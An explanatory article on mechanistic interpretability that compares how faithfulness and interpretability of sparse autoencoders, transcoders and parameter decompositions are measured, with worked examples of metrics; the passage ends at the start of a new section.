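# When more faithful decompositions of a neural network do not look more interpretable

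## Decompositions and the two demands made of them

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. One of its main methods is decomposition, in which researchers rewrite the numbers inside a network as a combination of many simpler units, hoping to understand the units one at a time. They want the decomposition to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes, and interpretable, meaning that a person or a language model can describe what each unit represents. Experiments have only partly confirmed many researchers' expectation that progress on one would bring progress on the other.

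### Activations, directions and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The network's activations at a given point are the numbers it computes there for a given input. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the residual stream holds 512 numbers per token.

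A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, so we can measure how far it lies along any direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic example from word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out at "queen", which suggests that one direction represents gender and another royalty. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction. Neurons, the individual entries inside an MLP, are also directions, each along a single axis, but not every neuron is a feature.

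Most individual neurons do not correspond to a single concept. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, so one active feature looks like faint activity in several others. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because overlapping features are then seldom active together.

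### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to pull superposed features apart. It takes an activation vector $x$, expands it into a longer list $z$ that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

The first step is the encoder. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent and gives that latent's activation; ReLU turns negative values into zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's own direction, a column of $W_d$, and adds up the results. Training then lowers a loss with two terms, the form that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use:

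$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The other is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' activations times a constant $\lambda$. With more latents than dimensions, there are endless ways to rebuild the same vector, and the penalty favours those that use few latents. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of each direction, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. A larger $\lambda$ means fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually report where an SAE falls on this trade-off by its L0, the average number of latents active on one token.

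The full set of latents is called a dictionary, and the researcher chooses its size. Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents.

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the network. It does not describe how an MLP turned one set of activations into the next, and tracing a latent through an MLP means going through a great many neurons, with an answer that holds only for the input at hand. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, studied a replacement for the MLP itself. A transcoder has the same shape as an SAE, but its training target is the MLP's output instead of its own input:

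$$\mathcal{L}_{TC}(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The direct contribution of one transcoder latent to a later one is then the product of the earlier latent's activation, which depends on the input, and a fixed number that comes from the weights alone. The fixed number lets researchers make claims that cover all inputs. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues could tell from the weights that one latent in GPT-2 small responds to the word endings "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", and so generally fires on Polish surnames. But the number describes the transcoder, so it is informative about the model only to the extent that the transcoder approximates the MLP well.

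In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained such transcoders with up to 30 million latents on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The loss is again squared error plus a sparsity penalty, now summed over layers. Replacing all the MLPs with the trained latents gives a "replacement model", which they can study as a stand-in for the original.

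Other methods decompose the weights, the fixed numbers that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), this parameter decomposition aims to find components that together reproduce the trained weights, with only a few of them active on any one input.

### Faithfulness and interpretability in a single latent

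The latent that Bricken and colleagues label A/1/3450 illustrates how the two demands differ. It is active on text in Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. In five sampled cases, however, the latent was inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent specific to Arabic script was active instead. Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with a simple statistical test for Arabic script. The description "Arabic script" still predicts fairly well where the latent is active, and in that sense the latent is interpretable.

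This evidence only relates the latent to the text. The SAE was trained on activations alone, and Bricken and colleagues point out that a latent could in theory reflect structure in the training data without being relevant to the network's function. To test this, they set the latent's activation to zero, ran the rest of the model and compared its predictions with the original ones. The model became worse at predicting Arabic script, and the only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that other scripts share. These results are evidence of faithfulness for this one latent.

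A whole decomposition has to meet a larger demand, because its latents must together account for most of what the layer does. A dictionary of fifty clear latents that left out nine tenths of the layer's behavior would be easy to interpret but unfaithful. The network's own neurons are exactly faithful, because they are the network, but they can be hard to interpret. The neuron whose activity follows A/1/3450 most closely, for example, responds to a mixture of non-English languages of which Arabic is a small part. Either property can therefore exist without the other. The dispute is over less extreme cases, in which researchers make a sparse decomposition more faithful or more interpretable and check how the other property changes.

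Matching can also be more or less strict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where each intermediate step also corresponds to a step in the model. In work on cross-layer transcoders, the largest replacement model for an 18-layer transformer gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues can make the outputs agree exactly on any single prompt by adding the missing error back in at each layer, but the corrected model may still reach those outputs by different mechanisms. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how similarly the two models respond to perturbations of their internal activations.

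The distinction between matching a model and making sense to people is older than these methods. Work on explainable AI in the 2010s mostly concerned explanations of single decisions, such as a heat map over the words of a sentence. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized many researchers for conflating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

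Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was true to the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether users perform better with explanations does not help either. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, though the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also expected that no explanation would ever be strictly faithful, because any explanation is an approximation and loses information, and they asked for a graded measure. That request is still partly unmet. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*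 (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since researchers have to rely on proxies whose conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

For researchers to call a latent interpretable, its description has to be true of the latent, not only plausible. "Legal terms" might sound like a convincing description of A/1/3450, but it would fail to predict where the latent is active. Whether the latent is faithful to the network is a separate question, as it was with heat maps.

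### Why many expected the two to agree

Superposition is the reason to expect that more faithful decompositions will be more interpretable. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a trained network may be a noisy, compressed version of a much larger and sparser one, in which every neuron stands for one feature. Cunningham and colleagues similarly assume that each activation vector is a sum of a few unknown feature directions, and they aim to learn a dictionary with one latent close to each direction. If the network works this way, there is a correct decomposition, and a latent that blends two unrelated features or splits one should increase either the reconstruction error or the number of active latents. Lowering the error at a given sparsity should then move the latents towards the network's own features. Because those features are meaningful, the decomposition that matches the network best should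 also be the easiest to interpret.

Early results were encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe latents and then predict their activity from the descriptions. SAE latents scored well above neurons, random directions, and directions found by principal and independent component analysis, although the advantage shrank in deeper layers and nearly vanished in the last. On a task where a model completes sentences with the right name, they could also shift its output to a chosen target by editing fewer SAE latents than principal components. Transcoders, which are trained to match a computation and not just a vector, seemed no less interpretable than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 latents of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 from a transcoder and 38 from an SAE. But beating neurons is a low standard, and these comparisons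 don't show whether, among sparse dictionaries of the same kind, the more faithful one is also easier to interpret.

The argument holds only if the network computes with sparse, meaningful features, the measures of faithfulness and interpretability track those features, and the features fit human concepts.

The best evidence that such features exist comes from toy models. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. When the features were often active, the network kept only the most important ones, as many as it had dimensions. As they became sparser, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions. These features were real because the researchers had put them in, but Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Bricken and colleagues take no side on whether a language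 model is composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact. They found a close match for A/1/3450 (a correlation of 0.91) in a second model with a different random start, which suggests the latent is not an accident of one training run. Both models learned from the same dataset, however, so the match could partly reflect the text. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) still lists as an open question whether SAE latents correspond to what a model uses, or instead reflect its training data or the SAE's own bias.

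Features may also have the wrong shape for the method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that using an SAE assumes that features are sparse and lie along straight directions. Shi and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles, each in a two-dimensional plane, though others dispute what the circles mean. An SAE will still produce a reconstruction when features form a circle, and one cannot tell from the loss that the assumption has failed.

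Sparse computation does not guarantee meaningful units either, as a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common, never occur together and each determine a different next token, and suppose the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict the next token exactly when A occurs but must otherwise split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though there is no superposition, and a faithful account of the network would have to contain a unit that means "A or B". Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a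 time, and the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

A further assumption is that the measures track the features, and it caused problems from the start. Bricken and colleagues wanted a single number to guide their training and tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data together. It did not generally correlate with how interpretable the latents seemed, and SAEs with hundreds of latents active at once could score better than sparser ones because their error was low. They instead used several signals, including manual inspection of the latents. Squared error weights a component of the activations by its size, but the network's output may depend heavily on a small component. On the interpretability side, Shi and colleagues observe that a feature someone can describe well in words "need not be used by the network".

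The fit with human concepts is the assumption with the least evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term alien concepts for concepts that matter to a model's computation but that no explanation could make intelligible to people. In its weak form, their opposing Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that most of the important behaviour of such a system is human-understandable. They argue that interpretability research cannot succeed without this conjecture, but not that it is true. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* finds that much research on SAEs makes a similar assumption, often unstated, that each latent will stand for something a human can interpret in isolation. In the discussion under the essay, its author argues that this is logically independent of whether features are directions. A network could compute mostly with features stored along straight directions,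 and those features could still be very hard to understand. A dictionary that recovered them exactly would be as faithful as possible, but people would struggle to name its latents.

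## Measuring how well a decomposition matches the model

Measures of faithfulness differ in how much of the model they test. The weakest compare a reconstruction with the activations at a single layer. Stricter ones replace the activations with the reconstruction and check the model's predictions, and the strictest also examine how the model arrives at them. A decomposition can do well on a weak measure and badly on a stricter one, so a claim that a method is "more faithful" means little unless we know which measure was used.

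### Matching one layer's activations

The cheapest measure is explained variance:

$$\text{Explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $x$ is the original activation vector, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. The denominator is the error from guessing the average activation every time. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one with the same error as that guess scores 0.

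Explained variance has the same weakness as squared error, because a component's size need not match its importance. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found a direction that had more variance than any other at its site but no real effect on the output after the first token of a text. According to Shi and colleagues, an SAE trained on squared error nevertheless devoted 593 latents to it.

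Shi and colleagues also describe the reverse case, an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) on vectors that represent concepts. Gurnee and colleagues split each vector into a small component, built from 16 directions that affect which words the model later produces, and a remainder. The small component typically held 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the matching component of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did this in only 5%. The models are proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. Still, an SAE that lost such a component could keep a high explained variance.

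A decomposition can also reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. In one setting, every feature was active equally often. In the other, a few features were common and most were rare, a long-tailed pattern closer to what researchers see in language models.

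They then trained four SAE designs on these vectors, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

| SAE design | Explained variance, long-tailed setting | Features recovered, long-tailed setting |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.71 | 7 to 9% |
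| TopK | about 0.71 | 43% |

Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones. When all features were equally common, the designs differed even more. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents on every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the hard limit makes training less likely to settle on another way of reconstructing the data.

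Such alternatives exist because 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space must overlap, so a sum of wrong directions can be close to a sum of right ones. Shi and colleagues report a similar result from another synthetic benchmark, where some encoders improved their reconstructions by exploiting the overlap between true directions without recovering those directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with a latent for every possible vector. It could reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active latent, but it would reveal no structure.

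The experiment shows that an SAE can reach an explained variance of 0.71 while missing more than nine tenths of the features. It does not establish how many features an SAE misses in a real model, because the artificial features were independent of one another, which real features are unlikely to be, and TopK's success shows that the failure is not inevitable. Results on real activations support the finding, since SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random values came fairly close to fully trained ones in explained variance (0.79 against 0.85). *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* also describes compute-limited training runs in which reconstruction error seemed to have converged while the directions learned from different random starts barely agreed.

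### Putting the reconstruction into the model

The next group of measures brings in the rest of the network. Researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, replace the activations with the reconstruction, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then check the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The simplest score is the increase:

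$$\Delta\mathrm{CE} = \mathrm{CE}_{\text{recon}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{orig}}$$

This measure often agrees with squared error. Among SAEs of different sizes with the same L0, Gao and colleagues found that lower squared error went with a smaller loss increase, following a clean power law. The pattern did not hold in some cases, such as when they changed the number of active latents after training. The two measures can also rank methods in opposite orders. *ReSAE* (2026) tests an SAE variant meant for replacing several layers at once. The variant explained less variance than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level, but it gave a lower loss when four layers of Pythia-1.4B were replaced and each was reconstructed from the original model's activations. With 320 active latents, its loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the untouched model. When later layers instead received activations altered by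 earlier replacements, ordinary SAEs did better with few active latents and the variant did better with 160 or 320.

A loss increase is hard to judge by itself, so many papers convert it into a percentage called loss recovered:

$$\text{Loss recovered} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{recon}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{orig}}}$$

$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the layer's activations are all set to zero. As *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, a score of 1 means the reconstruction matches the original loss, 0 means it is no better than zeroing the activations, and a negative score means it is worse.

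Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 10.0 when the layer is removed and to 3.3 when the reconstruction replaces it. Loss recovered is then (10.0 − 3.3) / (10.0 − 3.0), or about 96%.

This score looks nearly perfect mainly because the baseline loss is so high, at 10.0. Setting the residual stream to zero wipes out everything the earlier layers computed, so even a poor reconstruction looks good in comparison. Shi and colleagues note that some researchers use the average activation as the baseline instead of zeros. If that gave a loss of 4.0 in the invented example, the same reconstruction would recover only 70%. Scores with different baselines are therefore not comparable.

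An increase of 0.3 is also larger than it looks, because a language model's loss drops quickly early in training and then more and more slowly. The last few tenths can take up most of the training. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, therefore asked how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss as the altered one. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of the loss when they put it into GPT-4, but a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute would have the same loss.

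Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a measure they call pretraining compute recovered. They find the point in the model's training when its loss equalled the decomposition's, and report how much of the training was complete by then. Their method splits each weight matrix of a small language model into subcomponents, which are rank-one matrices (one column of numbers multiplied by one row). For each token, a second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is, on a scale from 0 to 1.

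| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less necessary ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those rated above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

In the last row, which is close to the invented example, the loss rises by 0.31, and the result is no better than the model was after 8% of its training. Even the rise of 0.01 in the second row is equivalent to losing nearly 18% of the training compute.

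A weakness of this measure is that it depends on how the original model was trained. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that comparing two models this way assumes both used their compute about equally well. Few papers report this measure, and the two results above differ in scope, since Gao and colleagues replaced one layer and Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed nearly the whole model.

All three loss-based scores also share a limitation, because they measure how well the altered model predicts text rather than how closely it resembles the original. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), loss recovered reaches 1.03 with 64 active latents, which means the reconstruction predicted the text better than the model's own activations did. That may be useful, but it is a departure from the model, so a score above 1 should not count as extra faithfulness.

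### Comparing whole predictions

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the altered model with the original directly, using the probabilities that each gives to every possible next token $v$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

$P$ is the original model's prediction and $Q$ is the prediction with the reconstruction in place. The divergence is zero only if the two are identical. In another invented example, the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1, and the altered model swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens. The loss is the same because the correct token still has a probability of 0.5, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

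In March 2024 Wes Gurnee used this measure to check whether SAE errors are harmless noise. Gurnee replaced each activation in GPT-2 small with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. If the errors were like random noise, both replacements should have changed the output about equally. In the residual stream, the reconstruction produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random point. The errors seemed to fall in directions that affect the output more than random ones do, which suggested that a lower squared error might not make an SAE more faithful.

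Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but questioned the comparison. Gurnee's random points were spread evenly over all directions, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved each activation along the difference between two other real activations, or between two artificial ones with the same covariance. These changes generally disturbed the output about as much as the SAE's errors did. The match was nearly exact at layer 6 but varied considerably among the other layers. On this evidence, SAE errors are less unusual than they first seemed, because they are about as damaging as a realistic change of the same size.

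The errors have structure and are not just noise that averages out. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* finds that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger SAEs mostly fail in the same contexts as smaller ones. Shi and colleagues add that the predictable share of the error vector is an average over coordinates and ranges from 0.15 to 0.72 between SAEs.

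### Reaching the output by the same route

Even if the KL divergence is zero, the altered model may reach its predictions differently from the original model. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares the problem to sorting, where many different algorithms produce the same sorted list.

One check is to compare the activations at all the layers after the replacement. Braun and colleagues measure the average squared difference

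$$\frac{1}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $l$ is the layer with the SAE, and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ and $a^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ with and without it. They compared two SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. One had learned to reproduce the activations and the other to reproduce the model's output. The loss increases were almost equal, at 0.145 and 0.144, but the second SAE's activations were much further from the original at every later layer. Its features could therefore be reaching the output by a path that the original model does not use. The blog post *faithful vs interpretable sparse autoencoder evals* gives this as a reason to consider later-layer match the better measure of faithfulness. But it is still a squared error, so it has the weakness of explained variance: it can penalise an SAE for dropping something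 large that has no effect.

A decomposition can closely match the model's activations at each layer and still be wrong about which earlier units caused which later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model that computes logical functions in several known steps. The cross-layer transcoder could replace a chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, giving an explanation that matched the model's behaviour but didn't show the intermediate steps.

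Circuit tracing can also measure how much of the model's computation passes through the error terms that Ameisen and colleagues add to make the outputs match. For an 18-layer model, Shi and colleagues report that 61% of the weighted influence from input to output ran through latents alone with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million latents, compared with 37% with separate transcoders at each layer. With the cross-layer transcoder, the other 39% passed through at least one error term, which nobody has interpreted. A decomposition can therefore match the model's output exactly while leaving a large part of the computation unexplained.

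The strictest of the routine tests checks whether the output stays the same after removing the units that a decomposition treats as unused on a given input. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that removing them all at once is too easy a test, because two units may push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both then leaves the output unchanged, even though the model uses both and removing either one alone would change it. They therefore require the output to stay nearly the same whichever combination of supposedly unused units is removed, fully or partially. In their notation, a subcomponent with estimated importance $g$ may be multiplied by any number $m$ between $g$ and 1, and the KL divergence from the original output should stay small for every permitted choice.

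Bushnaq and colleagues cannot try every combination of multipliers, so they search for harmful ones by adjusting the multipliers step by step to increase the KL divergence. They also use such a search in training. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. They conclude that their decomposition is somewhat robust to about 20 steps and "clearly not at all robust" to 160 or more. They also doubt that complete robustness would be desirable, so the right threshold for passing this test remains undecided.

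A more general drawback of removal is that it tests part of a model in conditions that never occur in normal use. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) studies circuits, which are subsets of a model's parts that researchers propose as the explanation of some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing everything outside it with substitute values. One circuit can then outscore another because it happens to work well with the substitutes, even if it is the worse account of what the intact model does.

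### Bounds that cover every nearby input

Averages over sampled text can hide rare failures, and a search for bad cases can miss the worst one. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use formal verification to get a guarantee instead. They start with a sentence and its paraphrases, collect the activations these produce at one layer, and take the whole region $\mathcal{H}$ that those activations enclose. An SAE is $\delta$-equivalent to the model on that region if

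$$\lVert H - \mathrm{SAE}(H) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } H \in \mathcal{H}$$

which means that no single number in the reconstruction is ever off by more than $\delta$. For a transcoder, the difference is between its output and the MLP's. The exact worst error is too hard to compute, but it can be enclosed from both sides. An attack that finds an error of some size proves that the worst is at least that large, and the verifier proves that it cannot exceed some higher value.

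At layer 1 of GPT-2, the verified limit for the SAE was below 1, and the model's own residual stream changed by similar amounts under adversarial inputs. In later layers the gap widened so much that Ladner and Althoff think it arguably rules out meaningful interpretation. The errors found by attack also grew, so the verifier's conservative bounds don't fully explain the widening. Transcoders generally had larger gaps than SAEs, as expected, because they have to imitate a computation.

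Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned an SAE for layer 6 with a loss that took the whole region into account, which lowered the verified limit by about 90%. The SAE also became sparser, averaging 13.9 active latents, 81% fewer than before. They infer that it became more interpretable too, though sparsity is only a rough proxy for interpretability. The set of active latents remained fragile. Of the 20 strongest on the original sentence, only two or three were certain to stay among the strongest under paraphrase. Some of this fragility may come from the model itself, since swapping one word for a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases.

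The guarantee covers every point in the region, which none of the other measures can do. But it still limits only the error in one layer's activations, so an SAE could satisfy a small $\delta$ and lose a small component that the output depends on.

### From decoding a feature to predicting interventions

Since these measures test such different things, Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels, according to the evidence each one needs.

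| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder can read the feature from the activations better than a guess made without them |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder can read it to within a stated error |
| 3. Identification | The method has found the feature's own direction |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same with the reconstruction in place |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
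| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to, both inside the model and in its behaviour |

Evidence for one level is not automatically evidence for another. Korznikov and colleagues tested the third level, which is only possible when the true directions are known. Loss recovered, pretraining compute recovered and KL divergence are evidence about the fourth. Adding the errors back in during circuit tracing ensures the fourth level on a single prompt but does not establish the sixth, because part of the agreement comes from the errors. Bricken and colleagues found evidence for the fifth level when they switched off the Arabic-script latent and the model got worse at Arabic.

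At the sixth level, researchers can use the replacement model to predict the effect of suppressing or inserting a feature, then make that change in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this as a more independent check than matching outputs. The features still come from the transcoder, but the original model produces the result, so a replacement that misrepresents the computation will tend to predict effects that don't occur.

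## Measuring whether people and language models can make sense of a unit

Researchers measure interpretability by giving a judge, either a person or a language model, some text and checking how much the judge can work out about a unit. In most tests the judge reads a short description of the unit and then predicts where it is active, while in others the judge sees only examples. Every result depends on which examples the researchers chose. Most published scores come from language models, so they are only useful if the models' answers agree reasonably closely with people's.

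### Predicting activations from a description

Nobody can label millions of latents by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore automated both the writing and the testing of descriptions, using GPT-4 to study the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 first reads extracts that show how active a neuron was at each token, and writes a short explanation. It then receives the explanation and some extracts without the activations, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $s_i$ and the true ones $a_i$:

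$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(a_i - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true values, and 0 means they have no linear relation to them. This procedure is called simulation because the judge has to imitate the unit.

A few strong activations can dominate the correlation. Suppose a unit's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 9, 0 and 1, and the judge predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.99, although the judge missed the weaker activation.

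According to OpenAI's summary, the dataset covers all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did, so a low score could be due to a poor explanation or a confusing neuron.

Simulation also overrates broad descriptions. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" has high recall, because it covers all the text that activates the latent, but low precision, because it also covers a lot of text that does not. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't". EleutherAI points out that simulation favours recall, so the overly broad description can still score well.

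*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets a stricter standard. It treats an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on every string that refers to a concept and on no others. Even the explanations to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates on this test.

### Detection and fuzzing

An SAE latent is inactive on nearly all text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue that a good description should therefore distinguish text that activates a latent from text that doesn't, and that the exact strength of the activation matters less. They propose two tests with yes-or-no answers.

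In detection, the judge reads the description and a few short extracts, and decides for each extract whether the unit is active anywhere in it. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses 50 extracts that activate the unit and 50 random ones, each 32 tokens long, and shows the judge five at a time. In an example from *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a latent is described roughly as "words for round or circular shapes". The judge picks from 15 extracts, one of which mentions the circular structure of a crater and another "the eleventh round" of a competition. A judge who follows the description would pick the first but not the second.

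Fuzzing works the same way but tests individual tokens. Some extracts have marks on the tokens where the unit was active, and others have marks on tokens where it was not. The judge reads the description and decides which extracts are marked correctly.

A common way to score such answers is balanced accuracy, which gives active and inactive examples equal weight:

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{correct "yes" answers}}{\text{active examples}} + \frac{\text{correct "no" answers}}{\text{inactive examples}}\right)$$

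Suppose a judge says "yes" to 8 of 10 active examples and to 1 of 10 inactive ones. The judge correctly labels 80% of the active examples and 90% of the inactive ones, so the balanced accuracy is (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85. Ordinary accuracy is also 0.85 here, but only because the two groups are the same size. With 10 active and 100 inactive examples, a judge who always said "no" would have an ordinary accuracy of 0.91, while the first judge, using a useful description and with the same error rates, would have 0.89. Their balanced accuracies would be 0.5 and 0.85.

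A description can achieve a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and still fall far short of picking out all and only the extracts that activate a latent. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a typical latent is active in less than 0.01% of contexts. Suppose the invented judge, with the same error rates, sees a million ordinary extracts, of which 100 activate the latent. It would answer "yes" to 80 of those and to 99,990 of the others, so more than 99.9% of its "yes" answers would be wrong. The description helps to distinguish activating from non-activating extracts when there are equal numbers of each, but it would be nearly useless for finding the latent's activity in a large corpus.

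Detection and fuzzing test different kinds of knowledge. A description that names the right tokens but not their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the tokens are common. One that gives the right kind of text but the wrong token can pass detection. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test. They also estimated that, with Llama 70B as the judge, detection would cost $588 and fuzzing $676 per 100,000 latents, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

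### Judging examples without a description

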